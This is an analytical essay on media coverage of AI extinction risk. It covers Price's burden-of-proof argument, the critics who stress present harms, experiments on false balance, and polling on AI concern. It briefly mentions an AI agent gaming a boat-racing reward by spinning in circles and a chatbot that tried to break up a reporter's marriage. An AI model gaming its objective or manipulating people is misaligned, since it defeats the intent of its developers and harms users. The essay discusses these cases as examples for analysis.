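In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. It called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Seven years earlier the journal had defended the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and Hawking after the think tank ITIF gave them a mocking Luddite award, according to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*.

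Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the editorial within a month. The philosopher Huw Price then developed the reply into a paper of his own. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.
2. Human extinction would be about as bad as a failure can be.
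3. Some of the leading scientists in AI warn of this risk, and the probabilities that people give for it are far from tiny.
4. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside must therefore show that its probability is extremely low.
5. Nature's editors and others who dismiss the risk have not shown this.

Skeptics bear a heavier burden of proof than warners, because showing that the risk is small enough to ignore takes far more certainty than showing that it is too large to ignore.

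Unequal burdens of proof are common in other fields. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful. Criminal courts, by contrast, put the burden on the prosecution because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests a limit based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per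 10 million flights. He calls this limit a very crude upper bound.

He concedes that the comparison with Challenger is imperfect, because the engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody had built the kind of AI that could cause extinction. The comparison has become somewhat closer since he wrote, because many people who build the strongest systems now warn of the danger too. But the Challenger engineers were warning about a known weakness in an existing rocket the night before its launch, while AI researchers still mostly worry about systems that do not exist yet.

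### A worked example

Suppose a safety program would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth and costs as much as other programs that would save 8,000 lives. With a world population of about 8 billion, the expected number of lives it would save is the probability of extinction × 1/10 × 8 billion.

| Probability of extinction without the program | Expected lives saved | Better than saving 8,000 lives? |
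|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 80 | No |

A warner who wants the program has to show only that the probability is above 1 in 100,000, while a skeptic has to show that it is lower. The computer scientist Andrew Ng estimates it at 1 in 10 million. If he is right, the money would do more good elsewhere.

However, a skeptic has to allow for being wrong. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Ng's estimate is correct and gives a 1% chance that the true figure is 5%. That person's overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the break-even point. To reject the program, the skeptic would need to be more than 99.98% sure of Ng's estimate. Price asks whether people who dismiss the risk have made a realistic estimate of this kind, and reporters could ask them this too.

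The same arithmetic can count against the program. If delaying AI raised the chance of extinction from some other cause, such as an engineered pathogen, by one in a million, the delay would add 8,000 expected deaths. The low bar therefore applies to the dangers of precaution as well as those of AI. Price's argument puts a heavy burden of proof on people who say there is nothing to worry about, but it does not show that any particular policy is worth having.

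### Pascal's mugging

One objection to Price's argument is that it seems to let anyone win by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. Even if you think the threat has only a one in a billion chance of being real, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives, so you should apparently pay. If you still refuse, the mugger can threaten more people.

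Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise a concern, and that a mugger has none. Price also argues that the objection is not really relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

The second reply works if the claimed probabilities deserve some trust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because nobody has past cases to count or an accepted theory to calculate from. Price answers that rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that a risk isn't small just because we are ignorant about it, but our ignorance doesn't support a figure of 5% either. His own limit of one in 10 million is so low that he still needs expertise to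 separate real dangers from muggings, so much depends on which experts he trusts and why they believe what they do.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it is about what people should do about a risk, not how probable the risk is. An emergency doctor who orders tests for a possible heart attack does not tell the patient that he is having one. Similarly, the stakes give editors a reason to cover extinction risk and to ask skeptics how sure they are, but not to make extinction sound more likely than the evidence suggests.

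### The skeptics' case

Many skeptics put the burden of proof on whoever makes the extraordinary claim. The World Economic Forum's *The RenAIssance* (2023), for example, describes extinction scenarios as a series of jumps that would each need "likely impossible" scientific breakthroughs, and accuses doomers of ignoring their obligation to provide scientific proof.

Price and these skeptics disagree less than they seem to. Someone who says that AI will kill everyone by 2030 should provide stronger evidence than someone who says that the chance is high enough to justify precautions. Reporters can easily turn the weaker claim into the stronger one. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and worries about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a date.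 A forecast needs a clearly defined event, and any date attached to it needs separate support. He also thinks that credible forecasters should state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds.

Skeptics also point to a long record of false alarms. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse among the catastrophes that never occurred. That record is a good reason to distrust people who sound certain of disaster. It is weaker evidence that no such disaster will ever happen, because no one would survive human extinction to record it. The zombie apocalypse was also never a serious forecast. The article then states that the people warning about AI are not right, which is the kind of confident dismissal that Price criticizes.

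Alarm can also do harm. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who accused "The AI Doc" of false balance, argues that people who believe the survival of the species is at stake will consider almost anything justified. She cites proposals to monitor computers, shut down open-source models and ban private development of AI, as well as talk of violence against laboratories and developers. The World Economic Forum article argues that proposed regulation is really meant to undermine open-source AI, which threatens the profits of big technology companies.

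An honest version of Price's calculation would include these downsides, though many have not happened. In late September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's post, Bode wrote that nothing had changed and that Congress had passed no AI regulation in the public interest, but he expected laws protecting the big companies in 2027.

Weiss-Blatt's other main argument is that reporters don't need to promote predictions of doom, because frightening stories already attract readers. A Microsoft executive said that the New York Times story about a chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage was among the most-read in the paper's history. A Guardian journalist reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared.

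Weiss-Blatt chose these examples because they were hits, so they show what readers click on but not that most AI coverage is frightening. Fewer than 3% of AI articles in the 27-country study mentioned existential risks. But if editors do print an extinction story, the clicks give them a reason to put the scariest estimate in the headline, and they could use Price's argument as an excuse.

Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the person's work. She names three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose money helped create hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk, and says that news stories rarely mentioned them. These are good questions, but Weiss-Blatt directs them only at stories that raise fears of out-of-control AI. Reporters should also ask them of skeptics such as Nvidia's Jensen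 Huang.

### The people a paired story leaves out

Some critics object to both the warner and the skeptic, saying that a debate between doom and optimism leaves out the harms AI already causes and the people who study them. In the Columbia Journalism Review, the linguist Emily Bender accuses "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and the spread of bias. When a 2023 letter called for a pause in AI development, she and Timnit Gebru had replied that the harm comes from companies that deploy automated systems now. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint about the letter. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

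Other academics blame reporters directly. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists who criticize "spotlight-seeking luminaries" for monopolizing the discussion and reporters for inviting them. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* attributed the imbalance to stories about superintelligence being vivid and easy to talk about, even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere.

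The complaint returned in September 2026. In The Intercept, Lennard found it suspicious that technology executives were warning of extinction just as opposition to data centers and AI in classrooms was growing. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, goes further and argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are really saying it deserves unprecedented investment. But Lennard mentions that AI stocks had fallen during those days of warnings, which does not fit the sales-pitch theory very well.

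These critics are right that a two-sided story usually leaves them out. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg spoke for people who had lost a job or a loan to a biased algorithm. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the strongest case for leaving them out of a story about extinction. He told a climate journalism group that if people neglect existential problems, there will be no civilization left for other problems to play out in. That is a reason to cover extinction, but newspapers can cover more than one subject. Price himself asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

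The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Critics say that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also have caused the worries about extinction. Even if hype did increase, people would not necessarily ignore present harms.

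### A test of the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and another only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading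 about existential risks changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

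If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The same rating rose slightly in the larger third study, so the drop was probably chance. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The researchers had no obvious wish to defend the warners, whose fears Hoes described in a post as "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which quotes the post, argues that worrying about one danger from AI usually makes people more open to worrying about others. The first study's increase in concern about immediate harms fits this idea, but the evidence for it was weaker in the third.

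Participants in the experiments read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could be very concerned about all of them, but newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, regulation and institutions' agendas.

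Existential risk and present harms may compete for attention at international summits. Existential risk was prominent at the AI summits of 2023 and 2024 but not at the Paris summit in 2025, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed the change because resources were limited. The change does not show that present harms received the attention that existential risk lost.

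People who want the public to act on AI have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. Weiss-Blatt's examples suggest that extinction headlines may win more clicks, but they may not hold people's interest for long.

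### One paragraph under four standards

In its July 2017 report *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence*, the AFP news agency wrote that Musk had long warned that people could become like pets to smarter machines, while Zuckerberg had promoted AI's potential to improve lives. The invented versions below show how each standard would change that sentence, using only facts that a reporter could have found at the time.

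Under equal room, each man gets 16 words:

Musk says machines could become so intelligent that people would have no more power than pets. Zuckerberg says machines will serve people unless their makers make serious mistakes, and calls doomsday warnings irresponsible.

This improves on AFP's sentence because the two men now disagree about the same thing, but readers still can't tell who is more likely to be right.

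For proportional room, a reporter could have used AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which about eight researchers considered work on badly chosen goals less valuable than other work for every one who considered it more valuable. Musk's share is then about a ninth:

Musk considers AI dangerous, while Zuckerberg says machines will serve people unless the people who build them make serious mistakes. Zuckerberg expects AI to make cars safer and help doctors diagnose disease, and he calls people who spread doomsday scenarios irresponsible.

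Readers would not know why Musk got four words or what he feared. A reporter who instead relied on the same survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome would have ended up giving both sides equal space again.

Weight-of-evidence reporting needs more space:

Musk says machines could become so intelligent that people would have no more power than pets. Zuckerberg says machines will serve people unless their makers blunder badly. Machines can already pursue goals that nobody intended. An OpenAI program trained to score points in a boat-racing game spun in circles instead of finishing the race. But no existing machine could overpower people, and researchers disagree about whether a future one would. In a recent survey, at least half of the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more if machines come to outperform people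 at every task.

This version is about three times as long as the first, but it is the only one that gives readers a reason to take Musk seriously and a reason to doubt him. It would take experiments to find out whether readers would change their minds.

Adjusting for the stakes moves the burden of proof to Zuckerberg:

> Musk says machines could become so intelligent that people would have no more power than pets. Even a small chance of such a disaster would justify precautions, and at least half the researchers in a recent survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Zuckerberg calls the warnings irresponsible but did not say on Sunday how he knows the chance is small enough to ignore.

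The second sentence is the reporter's own judgment about what people should do, so this version belongs in a column or an analysis. A news reporter could get most of the benefit by asking Zuckerberg how sure he was and Musk what downsides early regulation might have, then printing both answers in the third version.

None of the four mentions the harms AI is already causing. A reporter could fix that in one more sentence, for example by noting that Discover's expert thinks governments should start by regulating harms like biased algorithms.

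## What experiments show about paired experts and audience beliefs

Critics who say paired stories mislead the public need evidence that seeing two experts disagree changes people's beliefs. Psychologists have tested this with vaccines, climate change, economics and film reviews. Most of their experiments found that quoting one expert on each side makes experts seem more divided than they are. Nobody appears to have run the same test with a warner and a skeptic on human extinction from AI, so predictions about those stories must rely on experiments about other subjects.

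The usual explanation has two steps. Readers who see one expert on each side conclude that experts in general are divided, and then become less confident in the majority view. The psychologist Sander van der Linden calls perceived scientific consensus a "gateway" for this reason, according to PsyPost. In recent experiments on climate change, misinformation lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree, and those estimates predicted people's beliefs, worry and support for climate policies. The second step is harder to prove than the first because researchers can randomly assign who sees the misinformation, but not who ends up with a low estimate. Doubting climate change may itself lead someone to assume that many scientists doubt it too.

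### Vaccines and autism

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of news article. The articles presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an unrelated topic. People who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

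Effects of this kind tend to be modest. When Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch planned the first experiment in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), they expected a d of 0.34 based on earlier research on false balance, meaning that the two groups' averages would differ by 0.34 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, there is about a 60% chance that a randomly chosen person who had not read the balanced article would be more certain than a randomly chosen person who had, compared with 50% if the article made no difference.

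A modest change in belief can still affect what people do. Philipp Schmid told the European Science-Media Hub (2021) that balanced reports can make people less willing to vaccinate a future child.

But a second voice is not always harmful. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) combined the results of six experiments and found that audiences' attitudes worsened when nobody answered a person who denied the science. A paired story may therefore mislead readers more than an accurate one-sided story but less than an inaccurate one. Whether pairing Musk with Zuckerberg did harm depends on which story it is compared with.

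### When readers already know the count

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, gave people quotations from two opposing experts along with an exact count of expert opinion. The quotations still affected people's judgment, which suggests that balanced articles can mislead readers even when they have other information to go on.

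Three of Koehler's experiments used film critics as the experts. Online participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated each film's overall score on a review website. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and were divided over the other five. Some participants also saw an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, with labels explaining how Koehler had chosen them.

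People who saw the excerpts distinguished less clearly between the good films and the mediocre ones (d = 0.29 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second). The practical difference in the first experiment was tiny, as people who saw the excerpts gave the good films an average estimate of 88.4 out of 100, while those who saw only the counts gave them 90.0. The effect rose to 0.59 when Koehler made participants rate each excerpt before giving their estimate. He suggests that the effect may be stronger in ordinary news, where a quotation attracts more attention than a sentence about what most experts think.

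Participants' general impressions changed much more than their estimates. After all ten films, Koehler asked how much the critics had agreed. The average rating was 3.63 among people who had seen only the counts and 2.53 among those who had also seen the clashing excerpts, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. Some in the second group may have been thinking only of the two excerpts. Still, the result suggests that a reader who sees many paired stories could conclude that experts never agree, even if each story has little effect.

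Koehler's last experiment is the most useful for AI because it compared questions that experts agreed on with questions that they did not. Each of the 393 participants saw how a panel of leading economists had responded to one of four statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
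| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read comments from two economists, one who agreed with the statement and one who disagreed. The comments considerably reduced perceived agreement among economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but hardly changed it on automation and the minimum wage. They also made people less likely to say that economists agreed enough about the carbon tax and taxi fares to guide government policy.

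The order of the comments did not affect how much agreement people perceived, but it did affect whether they thought there was enough agreement to guide policy. On a five-point scale, their average rating was 3.25 when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's did. A reporter who gives both sides the same number of words can therefore still influence readers by choosing which comment comes first.

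Koehler offers several explanations without testing which is right. People may not take into account how a reporter chose a quotation. In an older experiment, people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalized from him to other guards, even though the researchers had told them he was unusually cruel. Two opposing comments may also lead people to imagine two camps and guess that about half the experts belong to each. Or the conflict may make people feel less sure of everything.

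Pairing opposing views often obscures a consensus, but other researchers have had mixed results. Koehler cites a 2004 study by Corbett and Durfee in which contrary research findings made the science in a newspaper article seem less certain, but a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. Jensen and Hurley found that a pair of conflicting articles increased uncertainty about one scientific controversy and reduced it about another.

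### Telling readers how experts divide

Reporters could try stating a consensus outright when quotations blur it. Imundo (2021) tested this with David Rapp, a psychologist at Northwestern University, in three experiments on climate change. Participants who read claims from people who rejected the consensus then thought that experts agreed less, whether or not a climate scientist's view appeared alongside. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But participants who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which described the broader agreement among experts, showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

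Imundo and Rapp's result is consistent with Koehler's finding that an exact count did not cancel the effect of paired comments. Koehler's comparison group also saw the count, so he measured how much of the count's benefit the comments took away. Imundo and Rapp's result suggests that a clear statement can help readers more than the contrarian's claims hurt them. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the two researchers think such statements could let reporters include fringe voices without making a settled question look controversial.

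Inviting more speakers from the majority side does not seem to work as well. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch had 887 participants, nearly all university students, read about an invented disease and watch a mock television discussion about its vaccine. Participants rated their attitudes and their intention to get vaccinated before and after watching. Some versions had three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, while others had five supporters and one opponent. The researchers also varied whether a supporter answered the opponents' claims. In two of the three experiments, some participants first read a warning explaining false balance.

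The table shows how well two remedies protected viewers from the opponents' influence in the two larger experiments. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in viewers' changes that a remedy explains, excluding variation explained by other factors.

| Remedy and outcome | 390 students | 396 students |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: attitude | 0.019 | 0.003* |
| Warning: intention to vaccinate | 0.037 | 0.018 |
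| Warning: confidence in the vaccine | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Five supporters to one: attitude | 0.001* | 0.005* |
| Five supporters to one: intention to vaccinate | <0.001* | 0.006* |
| Five supporters to one: confidence in the vaccine | 0.004* | 0.002* |

*Not statistically significant.

The warning helped a little, but outnumbering the opponents made no detectable difference, even when all the guests spoke. At least 80% of viewers correctly recalled how many people were on each side, so they had not overlooked the numbers. A direct reply to the opponents' claims worked better than either remedy, and in the last experiment it accounted for 12.9% of the variation in intention.

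These results are evidence against giving each side space in proportion to its expert support. If viewers do not treat five speakers against one as evidence, readers are unlikely to learn much from a difference in word counts. Answering a claim and stating the balance of expert opinion both look more promising. The warning would be awkward to use for AI because it encourages the audience to discount a fringe view without identifying it. Viewers who already thought Hinton or LeCun was a crank could take the warning as confirmation.

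### Tests of warnings about AI

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* came closest to testing a paired story on AI risk. About 570 Americans in four polls estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one argument for worrying about AI and gave a new estimate.

In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 80 polls. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

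A reply from the other side may therefore do more than cancel a warning. But AI Impacts compared different polls instead of randomly deciding who saw the counterarguments, which always came last and weren't attributed to anyone famous. The answers were also noisy. Participants found one text more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which AI Impacts presented as a threat to humanity.

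The argument from expert opinion did worst, although warners often use it. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but their own estimates beforehand had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. One reader of the post suggested that participants lowered their estimates toward the experts' figure. If so, reporting the median from surveys of AI researchers could make many readers less worried, even though warners cite the same figure as a reason for alarm.

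The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks, has tested the effects of real news items. In its first study, in December 2022, 500 American and Dutch participants watched or read items that included clips of Musk and Hawking. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, the group showed seven more items to 350 Americans, 50 per item. Average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

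The Observatory had no comparison group that read about something else. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction can easily guess the purpose of the next question, so some of the rise may not reflect a real change of mind.

Its results are also weak evidence on whether celebrities persuade people better than experts. A CNN clip of Hawking raised awareness more than a CNN clip of Stuart Russell. A Fox News article about Hinton's warning raised the average estimate by only about 4 points, while Yudkowsky's essay in Time raised it by 11, although Hinton has far better credentials. The items differed in length, content and outlet as well as speaker. With only 50 people per item, the share of people whose awareness increased would have to differ by about 20 points between two items for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

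More recent message tests suggest that citing prominent names persuades people less than warners might hope. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures raised interest in AI risk. The consultancy Engagious (2026) ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. A script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Engagious then replaced the three names with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which had a sizable persuasive effect. News of the attack was spreading when the company rewrote the script between rounds, so the names may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result supports Gerken's advice to report the evidence behind a claim.

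The way researchers measure persuasion also affects how large it looks. In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% then said they were more concerned. AI Impacts asked people for an estimate before and after they saw different material, and only 20% raised theirs. The difference in material may explain some of the gap, but people may also say yes out of politeness when asked whether something affected them.

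At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talked for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reports that among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

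Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them. Participants also became more confident in their answers, which does not fit the idea that hearing both sides makes an audience less sure.

But the two sides at the Harvard event were not evenly matched, because Soares argued his own case while Kestin raised other people's objections. At the Munk Debate, where the skeptics LeCun and Mitchell argued their own case, the vote moved slightly toward their side. The Harvard results also cover only about half of the 180 attendees, who had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group.

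None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear from a warner alone, a skeptic alone or both. Hoes and Gilardi used random assignment, but they tested headlines about different risks, not opposing experts. None of the AI studies measured how many researchers participants thought were on each side, which is the belief that false balance is supposed to distort.

### What pairing should do to beliefs about AI

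If Koehler's results apply to AI, a paired story should pull people's estimates of expert opinion toward an even split. Whether this exaggerates support for the warner or for the skeptic depends on what share of experts accept the claim in the story. The table assumes that readers start with an accurate estimate and that the story moves them one-fifth of the way to 50%. The one-fifth figure is invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the shift for AI. The AI figures come from the surveys of researchers described earlier.

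| Claim | Experts who agree | Readers' estimate after a paired story |
|---|---|---|
| People contribute to climate change | 97% | 88% |
| Good outcomes from advanced AI are more likely than bad ones | 68% | 65% |
| Extremely bad outcomes from AI have at least a 5% chance | 58% | 56% |
| Extremely bad outcomes from AI have at least a 25% chance | About 10% | About 18% |
| Existential risk is the most worrying thing about AI | 3% | 12% |

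Pairing a warner with a skeptic should therefore do little to mislead audiences when the claim is that the risk is too large to dismiss. It should mislead them more when either one makes an extreme claim that few researchers accept, and the error then favors the person who makes it.

Readers rarely start with an accurate estimate. Suppose someone believes that only 10% of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A paired story that moves this reader to 18% brings the estimate closer to the true figure of 58%. Someone who starts at 90%, perhaps after watching the news in September 2026, would move down to 82%, also closer to the truth. Because the same story can move two people in opposite directions, a study that reported only the average change might show no effect.

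Pairing experts may not make people less worried, even if it makes experts seem more divided. Most climate experts warn of danger, so doubt about the consensus tends to reassure people. Most vaccine experts say vaccines are safe, so doubt makes people more afraid. In AI coverage, pairing could have either effect, depending on what readers already believed. Readers who thought experts had ruled out extinction may worry more when they learn that some have not, while readers who thought experts agreed on the danger may worry less.

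The older experiments also measured errors against a known answer. Vaccines do not cause autism, so a reader who becomes less certain of this has been misled. No one knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so a reader who becomes less certain about it after hearing Hinton and LeCun may have learned something true. Researchers can check whether people know how experts are divided on AI risk, but not whether people have reached the right conclusion about it.

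Most of these experiments, like Hoes and Gilardi's, also measured only the immediate effect of a single exposure. Repeated exposure could strengthen the effect, as Koehler's ten films suggest, or people could stop paying attention. Koehler avoided topics on which participants had strong opinions, but by 2026 many people had strong opinions about AI and Musk.

Koehler's participants knew that both comments came from experts, so they could reasonably treat them as evidence of what experts think. A story about two celebrities, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, doesn't give readers the same reason to draw conclusions about AI researchers. But Imundo and Rapp found that contrarians lowered perceived agreement whether or not they had expertise, so readers may draw such conclusions anyway.

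An experiment could test these predictions by showing all participants the results of a survey of AI researchers and also showing half of them quotations from a warner and a skeptic. Everyone would then estimate what percentage of researchers accept the claim. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with about 150 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 18%. Detecting the fall from 58% to 56% would take about 4,000 in each group.

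## Whether coverage moved public opinion on AI risk

Americans became much more concerned about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By September 2026, liberals were much more worried than before that AI would end humanity, while conservatives' worry had hardly changed. News coverage could have contributed to both changes, but polls cannot show how much. They also provide no evidence on whether reporters affected opinion by pairing warners with skeptics.

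### What each account predicts

If coverage moves opinion, concern should change soon after a burst of news, especially among people who saw it. If coverage only reflects an existing dispute, as indexing suggests, opinion should follow factors outside the newsroom, such as what AI systems do, people's experiences with them and what researchers believe.

The effects of events and of news coverage are hard to separate because people learn about most events from the news. Hardly anyone had direct experience of the cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so if worry rose afterward, both the attack and the coverage of it were causes. A clearer test would need heavy coverage without a new event, or an event that reporters ignored. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 came close to being coverage without a new event, since its impact came from what he said about his colleagues' fears,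 not from a new accident. But within a week Dario Amodei had called for slower development and the president had called the danger a hoax, which makes the effect of the post hard to isolate.

Comparing expert and public opinion gives a rough test of whether coverage moved the public. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers became somewhat less worried about extremely bad outcomes, while the public became more concerned about AI. The two groups were answering different questions, but the public does not seem to have been following the average researcher. It may have been following the researchers it heard from, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. If so, coverage mattered, because reporters helped decide which researchers the public heard.

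### The same questions over time

Pollsters can detect a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare because most surveys measure opinion at one point in time.

The only polling comparison that covers the years when Musk, Zuckerberg and Pinker were speaking publicly about AI risk comes from Monmouth University. It asked Americans in 2015, the year after Stephen Hawking's BBC interview, and again in January 2023 how worried they were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%. Celebrity warnings may have caused some of that rise, but so may the release of ChatGPT two months before the second poll. Without data from the years in between, the polls can't show whether worry changed when Musk and Zuckerberg quarreled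 in 2017.

Later polling series have more data points. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI could wipe out the human race, and YouGov (2025) reports results on the same concern from March and June 2025. YouGov also tracks what effects people expect AI to have on society, most recently in a poll of 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

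| Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (Dec. 2022), 52% (Aug. 2023), 51% (Aug. 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | 43% (Nov. 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (Dec. 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) |

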